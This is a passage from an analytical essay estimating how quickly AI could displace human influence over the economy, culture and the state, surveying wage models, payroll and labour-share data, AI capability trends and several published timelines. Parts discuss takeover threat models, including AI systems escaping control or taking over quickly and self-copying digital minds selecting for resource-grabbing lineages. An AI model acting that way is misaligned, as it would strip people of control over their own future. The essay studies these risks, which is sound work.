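# How fast gradual disempowerment could unfold in the economy, culture and the state

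## What the gradual-disempowerment thesis says about time

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step. The thesis comes from a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, which first appeared in January 2025 and, in a peer-reviewed version, that July. In the July version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if no person or AI system seizes power. They contrast this with the abrupt takeovers usually discussed in AI safety, where a system outgrows human control and seizes power.

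The thesis starts from the claim that modern life has gone fairly well for ordinary people because economies, armies and governments could not run without them. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2025) that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI comes to do what people do more cheaply, people will no longer be needed. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

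Whether gradual disempowerment is a problem for people alive today or for their great-grandchildren depends on how fast it happens, but the six authors say surprisingly little about speed.

### The argument in six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Large societal systems, such as markets and governments, serve human preferences fairly well at present. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
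2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought in order to function at all.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
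5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, with no realistic way back.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the end state an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The term includes extinction, but also a comfortable population that has lost all say over its future.

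No step in this argument includes a rate, but some steps need one before anybody can predict when disempowerment would happen. The claim that people's influence weakens as reliance on them falls leaves open how long the weakening takes once the reliance has gone. It might take a year, or a century if laws and habits hold. The claim that the systems affect one another also leaves open how much time passes between a change in one system and the matching change in another.

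### Two ways people keep a system in line

The gradual-disempowerment thesis distinguishes explicit control from implicit alignment, and most questions about timing depend on the difference. Explicit control means people deliberately steering a system, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it cannot run without their work, taxes, attention or obedience.

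In the economy, a shopper exercises explicit control by giving up a brand of coffee over how its maker treats farmers. Implicit alignment works without anyone intending it. The coffee company pays its pickers and clerks because it cannot sell coffee without them, and when they spend their wages, other firms have a reason to make what they want. The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, roughly indicates how much money reaches people this way.

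Culture, too, is steered both deliberately and implicitly. Parents steer it deliberately when they campaign to get phones out of schools. Implicit steering happens when groups with harmful customs fail. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and have almost none today, because a sect that forbids having children struggles to replace its members. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks one of the paper's best points is that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and so alive. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, that limit lapses. The result may be cultural drift, in which values and customs change without being corrected by the failure of groups that adopt harmful ones. The Shakers took well over a century to dwindle, however, which suggests that this correction was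 always slow and that a society could lose it without noticing for decades.

Citizens exercise explicit control over the state when they vote out a government. A government that relies on income tax and conscripts also has to keep its people employed, healthy and reasonably willing to cooperate, whatever its ministers believe about democracy. The closest existing example of a government without that constraint is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income that does not depend on its citizens' work, such as oil revenue.

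Explicit control often depends on implicit alignment. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer cannot manage without the strikers. A ballot formally counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but somebody has to honour the result, and according to the thesis, governments have done so partly because they needed the voters. The hardest question in the thesis is how much explicit control survives once implicit alignment has gone, and the definitions cannot answer it.

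Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Relative disempowerment is hard to spot because it can begin while living standards are rising, and the two kinds may occur far apart in time.

Duvenaud described to Wiblin a possibly long period of comfort before the frightening phase. At first services get cheaper and better, people enjoy "luxury apartments or something like that", and the machine economy grows around them without much pressure to push them further aside. The frightening phase comes once that economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again, perhaps land or power, so that people must compete with machines for it. He does not say how many doublings that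 would take, and the time they take depends on the growth rate. If, for example, scarcity returns after a thousandfold expansion, or about ten doublings, it is some 230 years away at growth of 3 percent a year, but only ten years away if the machine economy doubles every year.

Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, added in an aside that people might lose the competition for political power "on a faster scale", well before anyone runs short of land. He therefore thinks people could lose control of the state while they are still comfortable.

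### What "gradual" means

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "gradual" to mean that AI capabilities grow in increments, without a jump, and that no AI systems or people coordinate to seize power. Neither condition specifies how long the process takes. For example, a firm with fifty clerks that replaces one a week with software is proceeding gradually, but it will have replaced them all within a year.

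Kulveit and colleagues give no number of years, and their remarks about speed point in different directions. They observe that societal systems can change radically within years, but also note that democratisation in South Korea and Taiwan took two generations, or about 50 to 60 years. They allow that the economy, culture and the state may become misaligned (stop serving human preferences) at different rates. They also expect AI to make culture evolve faster than it has, and change in each of the three systems to drive change in the others.

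The Korean and Taiwanese cases show how the first two remarks can both be true, though they seem to conflict. South Korea became a republic in 1948 and spent most of the next four decades under authoritarian rule. In 1987, mass protests in June led to a direct presidential election in December. Taiwan's government lifted martial law the same year, after 38 years, and the island first chose its president by direct vote in 1996. Economic growth, schooling and a new middle class took decades to build up, but the institutions changed within months in South Korea and in under ten years in Taiwan. Whether the change seems fast or slow depends on whether it is dated from the protests or from the first factories.

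The two generations South Koreans took to win their election are not a reliable guide to how quickly states could stop responding to their citizens. South Koreans had to organise, at some risk, whereas a government that no longer needs its people's labour may not have to organise or repeal anything. But people who already have rights, courts and the vote start from a much stronger position than the Koreans of 1948 did. The two cases show that political change on this scale can be fast or slow depending on the stage examined, but they provide no estimate of how long the reverse change would take.

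### Timetables from other writers

Other writers have been bolder about dates. The trouble is that they are mostly timing different events.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described something close to the thesis in a catalogue of ways humanity might lose its future. In one of them, evolutionary competition erodes human potential or core human values. He thought this process might take a "relatively long" time to complete, but gave no figure. He also thought that near-term choices could make this outcome inevitable, and that this kind of competition might be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun. On this view, the last chance to avoid the outcome may come soon even if the outcome itself is remote.

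Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, separates the same two moments and dates both. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives an 80 percent chance that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, before the end of 2029. He gives a 35 percent chance to a sudden scenario, in which people lose control of one of the first such systems and go extinct as a result. He gives a separate 50 percent chance that humanity survives the arrival of AGI and then gradually cedes control of the Earth to it. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050.

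Critch divides industry into a machine economy, which builds and maintains machines (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight), and a human economy, which serves people (health care, farming, education, entertainment). In his scenario, once firms have automated enough of the machine economy for it to sustain itself without people, it can grow while the human economy shrinks, and people eventually die of pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of these. His window of 2030 to 2040 is for the handover of control, and the deaths follow about a decade later.

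These probabilities are Critch's own estimates. He cites more than ten years of private forecasting practice in support of his AGI date, but gives no separate argument for why the handover should take about ten years once AGI exists. He does give a reason to doubt that culture would slow it down. He expects 1 to 10 percent of humanity to tolerate the displacement of people, and to gain power by doing so, while everybody else objects. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already feel this way. If he is right, a slow-moving majority culture protects nobody, because the process depends on an attitude that a minority already holds. One person's conversations with colleagues are weak evidence for that, but even without them, the speed at which most people's opinions change matters only to the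 extent that most people have power over those doing the automating.

A third timetable comes from *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The post makes several optimistic assumptions: AI systems are moderately likely to be somewhat nice, experiments on early systems tell researchers something useful about later ones, defences catch dangerous runaway systems, and the Earth gets special protection. It does not assume a global halt or a complete solution to the problem of making very powerful AI reliably share human aims. Under these conditions, the author guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after the takeoff, though a footnote calls 80 very unrealistic.

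This timeline runs from the takeoff, whenever that comes, until ordinary humans are gone. Humans lose their influence much earlier. In the scenario the post borrows from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, unmodified people are already too slow to take part in the main economy while the Earth is still a protected zone. The post expects decades rather than millennia because of selection among digital minds, which can copy and alter themselves. Some lineages will grab resources more greedily than others, and these will come to predominate even if the first digital minds were kind. Because these minds run so fast, a calendar year could hold hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time and many generations of copies.

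That last idea matters to anyone who expects culture to change one generation at a time, because that expectation assumes that the carriers of culture live about eighty years. If AI systems carry a good part of culture, they could replace one another very quickly even if human turnover stays the same. The post's author admits to being very uncertain about the model, and its assumptions (minds near the limits of intelligence, a contest over the solar system) are far removed from any labour market. The argument is about where competition leads if nothing stops it, and the number given is a guess.

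Only one of these writers derives a timetable from an explicit model. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, sets the scene around 2049 and asks how long human institutions would keep the ability to contest and change what AGI systems recommend. Call that ability C. Each year it shrinks according to the rule

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

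where D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI, δ is the yearly loss that comes from delegating, and α is a further loss in years when officials do not exercise their own judgement. As C falls, D rises, so the decline feeds itself. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding human expertise costs more than any institution will pay, and Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible. With δ at 8 percent and α at 9 percent, the institution crosses the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Lower rates (3 and 2 percent) give 40 to 50 years, and higher ones (15 percent each) give 8 to 12.

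Those figures follow from the assumed rates of forgetting. With everything delegated and no practice, the baseline institution loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity a year, so capacity halves in a little under four years. At the low rates, it halves in about thirteen and a half years. The assumed rates are shaky. Sahoo takes them from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, and in one place reads a measured decline of 10 to 15 percent a month as support for a rate of 10 to 15 percent a year. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to more than 70 percent a year. The historical check is no better. In it, US federal spending on prevention falls from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, although the whole federal budget in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion.

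The model contains a single quantity, institutional capacity, with a single set of rates. Sahoo writes that the economy, politics and culture decay together, but the equations cannot make one of them decay faster than another, and better data would not fix this. The model is still useful for showing that uncertainty about the rate of institutional forgetting alone produces a range as wide as 8 to 50 years.

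Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, where doom means that almost everything he values has been destroyed. This estimate doesn't distinguish a collapse in 2035 from one in 2095. It also covers every route to disaster, and he thinks the most likely future is a mix in which gradual disempowerment is partly complete when AI systems escape control or take over quickly. In that case the gradual process would never finish, and nobody would learn how long it would have taken.

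### Three things to time

Much of the disagreement about pace dissolves once one asks which clock somebody is reading. Three quantities are worth keeping apart:

- AI use is how widely a system employs AI.
- Dispensability is how far the system could keep running without human participation.
- Loss of influence is how far people can no longer change what the system does.

An imaginary office decides claims for disability benefit. Two years after it buys an AI system, every caseworker uses it to summarise medical files, so AI use is complete. The office would still stop working within a week without its caseworkers, who ring doctors and handle unusual cases. By year twelve, the software can do all that too, and the office could run with no staff. The legislature can still rewrite the rules, and claimants can still win before a judge. This remains true until year thirty, by which time no official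 or judge can follow how the system weighs a file, and new rules no longer affect who gets paid.

A journalist who counts software licences will report that AI took over disability benefit in two years, when the whole process took thirty. A minister who points to the appeals court will say in year twenty that nothing fundamental has changed, although the process is two-thirds over. Both are measuring something real. There may also have been a point around year twelve, when the office let its last experienced caseworkers go, after which nobody could easily have restored human judgement. That would be the date Bostrom worried about, and none of the three measures shows it directly.

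The steps in the example need not happen in that order either. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says human control over states is already weak in many places, and his clearest case is North Korea. The government there depends heavily on its people's labour and obedience, but they have almost no say in what it does. People can also keep political influence after employers stop needing them. In most democracies, few employers need retired people, but politicians court them at every election. A forecast would therefore be wrong to infer that people have lost control just because AI can do their work, or that they have kept it just because employment is high.

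### Two assumptions about pace

With the clocks separated, the disagreement that remains comes down to two assumptions about culture and the state.

On one view, culture and the state change over generations, however fast the economy changes. The argument is that values settle early in life, so a population's views change mostly as older people die and younger people with different views come of age. Constitutions, courts and civil services also outlast the circumstances that produced them. If AI displaced most workers within ten years, people would then have another 25 or 30 years in which they earned little but still voted, owned property, and lived among neighbours and officials who assumed that humans should be in charge. They could use that time to secure incomes and legal protections that do not depend on anyone needing them.

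The rival assumption is that culture and the state change as fast as the economy displaces people, or lag by a few years at most. Davidson's limit, that culture has to keep people productive, would lapse as soon as productivity no longer depended on people. Cultural change also doesn't have to wait for older people to die, because living people can change their minds. Duvenaud told Wiblin that joblessness itself would lead governments to restrict protest. They tolerate protest and civil disobedience today, he said, because most people have work to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population were idle and angry, he thinks, a state that allowed agitation as freely as today would collapse. Governments would also have lost an old reason for restraint, since an economy that runs on human labour needs people who can move about freely. Wiblin pointed out that the same idle millions would be formidable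 activists. They might win before the crackdown came, and that would probably depend on whether soldiers and police were still human.

Culture and the state could change at different speeds. Governments might react within an election cycle to a change in where their revenue comes from, while attitudes to work, family and machines take fifty years to shift, or culture might move faster than the state. For culture, the key evidence is how much of a large change in values comes from people changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones. For the state, it is how many years pass between a government no longer needing a group of people and that group losing its political influence.

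## Automation scenarios and labour data: how fast the economy could stop needing workers

Judging whether culture and the state would lag behind the economy requires some idea of how fast the economy would move. Estimates range from about three years to several decades. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about adoption, because some forecasters base their estimates on what AI can do and others on what firms already use.

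### Why wages could rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out what happens to wages as machines become able to do more tasks. Kulveit and colleagues based the only graph in their paper on the result. Korinek and Suh divide all human work into tasks much smaller than a job. Teaching a class, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, interpreting a student's question and reading the faces in the room. They then rank these tasks by complexity, which they would measure by the amount of computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, and walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy.

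Automation moves along this line, starting with the simplest tasks. Either machines or people can do the tasks it has reached, and only people can do the rest. The tasks also depend on one another, so more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with ten ovens and one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can manage.

Call the share of tasks that machines can do Φ, the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) K, the amount of labour L and general productivity A. Korinek and Suh's simulations use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that one task replaces another rather badly. With that value their formula for total output simplifies to

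Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

and, if A and L both equal 1, the wage is

w = (1 − Φ)² × Y²

Both formulas hold until Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L), the point at which labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Beyond it, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

If there are four units of capital for each worker and this ratio stays fixed, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
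|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages more than double at first. Machines take over the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which firms pay well for because they are now the bottleneck. But each further step concentrates the same workers in fewer tasks, where an additional worker adds less. Between 60 and 80 percent automation, the wage falls by about three-fifths, even though a fifth of all tasks still need a person. Automating that last fifth does not change pay any further.

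Korinek and Suh give a harsher example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend more tightly on one another. Wages in this example rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by some 85 percent once machines can do around 83 percent. Because wages rise until shortly before the collapse, healthy wage growth today is poor evidence that a collapse is far away, though it isn't evidence that one is near either.

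Wages would also collapse before workers became dispensable. The wage reflects what one more worker adds, which is very little at 80 percent automation. But if every worker in the example went home, output would fall to zero, because nobody would be left to do the remaining fifth of the tasks. A strike by everyone would therefore still stop the economy, even though a strike by a few people would fail. People could lose their individual bargaining power well before their collective power, provided they could organise.

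### Five years, twenty years or never

Korinek and Suh's model takes the speed of automation as an assumption. They based their two main scenarios on a May 2023 statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their "baseline" scenario reaches full automation in 20 years and their "aggressive" one in five. Both begin with machines able to do about 61 percent of tasks, a figure they chose because it gives a realistic labour share of income of 66 percent.

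In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years. With the starting 4.6 units of capital per worker, they collapse when the automated share passes 82 percent, and a share that climbs steadily from 61 to 100 percent in five years does so in a little under three. The same calculation gives about eleven years for the baseline scenario, assuming nobody invests. In the simulation people do invest, and the extra capital keeps labour scarce for longer. Wages rise slightly before collapsing, still short of full automation. Output growth afterwards settles at 18 percent a year.

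Korinek's plainer summary of this work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. The race matters most if there are some tasks machines can never do. In that case, with Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep rising as long as automation removes less than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks still need people. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, automation removes only 1 percent a year.

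In one variation, a tenth of output depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even at the business-as-usual pace. In another, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, perhaps those of priests and judges, and enough of these would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

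Korinek and Suh leave out delays in adoption, the friction that matters most for forecasting. In their model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it profitably. Three years is therefore close to a lower limit on how long a collapse would take, because it assumes that capability advances rapidly and nothing slows adoption. The model also assumes that everyone stays employed, so displacement lowers pay but never causes joblessness, and that a single representative household owns all the capital, so falling wages don't make anybody poor.

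### What payrolls show so far

Employment shows no sign yet of a general collapse. The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. By then, employment at these firms had grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had grown by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could do or speed up.

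Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their numbers fell by about 11 percent over the period in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have 110 young workers for every 89 they have now. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly responded.

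Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks once they allow for differences in education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. This pattern is the most persuasive evidence for an AI effect, since neither high interest rates nor the decline of remote work would obviously affect those jobs more than others.

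The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. If employers did nothing else, an occupation would shrink only as its members quit or retired, and the last of them might stay for forty years. Employment would then change at the pace of cohort replacement, a slow process usually associated with culture. But employers might still turn to layoffs. A hiring freeze is the cheapest way to cut staff, so we would expect it to come first whether or not layoffs follow.

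Two well-known 2025 studies found almost no effect of AI on the labour market. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official employment records. Many of the workers used chatbots, which saved them about 3 percent of their working time on average. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close enough to zero to rule out an average change of more than 1 percent. In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with the pace during earlier waves of computing. The mix was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and some of that acceleration predated ChatGPT.

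These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI at work meant a chatbot that answered questions, and they mostly cover people who already had jobs, so they reveal little about people whom no firm hired. The Yale method detects movement between occupations, but it would miss an occupation that kept its size while losing its youngest workers. All three studies found that AI had not reduced employment across the economy during the years they cover. They cannot show how software that works unsupervised for a day will affect employment.

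Adoption figures depend heavily on whether a survey covers workers or firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that close to half of US workers use AI. When the US Census Bureau asked firms in mid-2025 whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, only about 9 percent said yes, up from under 4 percent in September 2023. An employee who tidies emails with a chatbot counts in the first figure but probably not in the second. The Census figure is more than a year old and surely too low by now, but the gap is a warning that workers can take up a tool in months while their employers leave the work organised as before.

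### Why 49.6 percent does not mean AI has taken ten points

The national accounts appear to show a larger change than the payroll data. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, which is all income earned from production in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that corporate profits reached a record share. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of the US economy held at around 60 percent for more than a century, so a reader could easily conclude that AI has already cut it by ten points.

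The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them would exist even if nothing had changed in the economy for decades. The 49.6 percent covers only what employers pay their employees. The 60 percent comes from the Penn World Table, an international database, which adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour. The earnings of a plumber with her own business, for example, count as labour income only in the second figure.

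It is safer to follow one series over time, such as the labour share that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a US government agency, publishes for businesses outside farming. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces it from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026, with most readings since 2010 between 54 and 57. One quarter later it was 52.8 percent, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a November speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Most of the fall therefore happened before people had chatbots. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the claim of a century of stability, at least for American business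 in recent decades.

Even the latest dip in labour's share of income could have happened without any workers being replaced. If chip makers and data centre owners earn exceptional profits during an investment boom, total income rises and labour's share falls, even if wages stay the same. If wages are 50 out of a total income of 100, two extra units of profit lower labour's share to about 49%. A lasting decline would still matter, especially to governments that rely on taxing wages. But to show that AI was displacing people, researchers would want to see the share fall together with employment or pay in exposed jobs, and so far that has happened clearly only for young workers.

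### How fast AI's abilities are growing

All of these figures describe the past. Those who expect rapid displacement put more weight on the trend in AI capabilities, especially as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. In March 2025 the best public systems had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

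A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027, and more than a working year by the end of 2028.

Statisticians have tested the trend and it holds up reasonably well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which amounts to little more than four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the subtler problem that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from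 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's public systems are well past that easier range.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they infer that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates for the automated researcher between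 mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the group's own model, once adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the same model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. An error that large is a reason to trust the model's later dates less, including the last one above, and the forecasters admit they do not know what went wrong. Still, their errors have been modest by the standards of this debate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. If the new forecast is too fast by the same proportion, something they expected in a year would take about sixteen months.

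### Whether firms can keep up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this sort of forecast times the wrong stage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. They expect this last stage to take decades for AI, as it did for electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained people to run them. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to go slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and the law often requires a named person to answer for them. Much of what an experienced employee knows is also unwritten,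 so a firm cannot simply hand it to a machine.

The comparison with electricity works well for organisations but less well for the technology. A factory owner in 1900 needed wires, motors and eventually a new building. A firm in 2026 can reach AI over its existing internet connection and use it to rewrite the firm's procedures. The firm may also have less choice about adopting AI than the factory owner had about electricity. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power, that they are not subject to payroll taxes or minimum wages, and that firms which insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. New firms also have less to reorganise. A new insurer, for example, may have no claims department. If such entrants can win customers quickly, the slowness of established firms protects their employees only until the firms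 fail. However, licences, long contracts and customers' trust hold new entrants back, as they did long before AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how displacement could begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to do a job soon, students stop training for it and firms stop teaching beginners, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more necessary. The shortage of young workers in exposed occupations is at least consistent with this.

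Capability on a test also differs from usefulness at work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. In the notes to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR writes that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Such a horizon is closer to what a new hire with no background could do in that time, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has begun to test work of this kind, and the results are less impressive. When it asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

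OpenAI published figures from its own laboratory in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They had a 79 percent success rate at monitoring the training of new models, but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models efficiently.

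The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI's ability on tests and in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Those based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for the same systems, and 41 times as long as Google's. If ability in real work grew as fast as ability on METR's tests, it would increase 33-fold, or about five doublings, in a year and a half. That delay would hardly affect a comparison with generational change.

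Naam's more damaging calculation is that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI increased far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the tests would become steadily less informative about real jobs, which would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case. But his figures cover only four months at one company. Researchers also tend to give AI harder work as it improves, which could hold down its success rate.

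The evidence is incomplete for both a quick and a slow transition. People who expect a quick one can cite good measurements of how AI performs on well-defined computer work, but almost none for nursing, plumbing or running a school. The case for a slow transition rests on well-documented histories of machines that people had to install. No past technology could do part of its own installation, as AI might.

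### When software does the shopping

People matter to the economy as customers as well as workers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 percent of US output, so firms would still have to please people who lived on investments or government payments instead of wages. People could lose that influence if they ran out of money or stopped making their own spending decisions.

Personal agents that buy things for their users have made the second possibility concrete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is under 3 percent of the two countries' population, but quick for a new kind of product. OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans,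 and on 2 December opened it to anyone paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

Having an account is a measure of AI use, but it is weak evidence of who is in charge. A user who asks an agent to buy her usual coffee at the best price gives up almost no influence. If she asks it to keep the kitchen stocked, she lets it choose the brand, and a coffee maker would then do better to appeal to the agent than to her. A boycott would work only if people remembered to tell their agents about it. Even so, the money is still hers, and she can quickly take back the job. For the next few years, lost wages look like a much bigger threat to consumers' influence than delegated shopping.

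### A range of five to thirty years

Economic displacement can be dated to the point when firms could do without most of the work people now do for pay and have largely reorganised to do without it. Based on evidence to the end of 2026, a reasonable range for reaching that point is 5 to 30 years, or roughly 2031 to 2056.

The short end of the range, five years, assumes that the AI Futures Project is about right, that AI can do nearly all office work by sometime in 2028, and that competition forces firms to reorganise within about three years. That is possible for office work, but five years is an extreme case for the whole economy because capable robots would also have to be built in large numbers almost at once. The long end assumes that AI is adopted nearly as slowly as electricity was, with some time saved because AI needs no new wiring. It also allows extra time for physical and personal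 work that is hard to automate.

Given how quickly the technology is improving, office work will probably be automated in the first half of the range, and manual and care work in the second. Children born today would just be starting school when the economy stopped needing most workers at the short end of the range, and would be adults at the long end, about a generation from now.

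## Same-sex marriage in US opinion: how much cultural change waits for new generations

If the economy could stop needing most workers within 5 to 30 years, culture would slow disempowerment only if values took longer than that to change. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson partly relies on values changing that slowly. He considers an objection to his own view, in which people come to think that AI systems deserve to inherit the future, or stop caring what happens in twenty years' time. He replies that culture often changes radically because the older generation dies off, "but that won't happen here". He expects people in that future to live long lives, so those who hold today's values would still be around to defend them.

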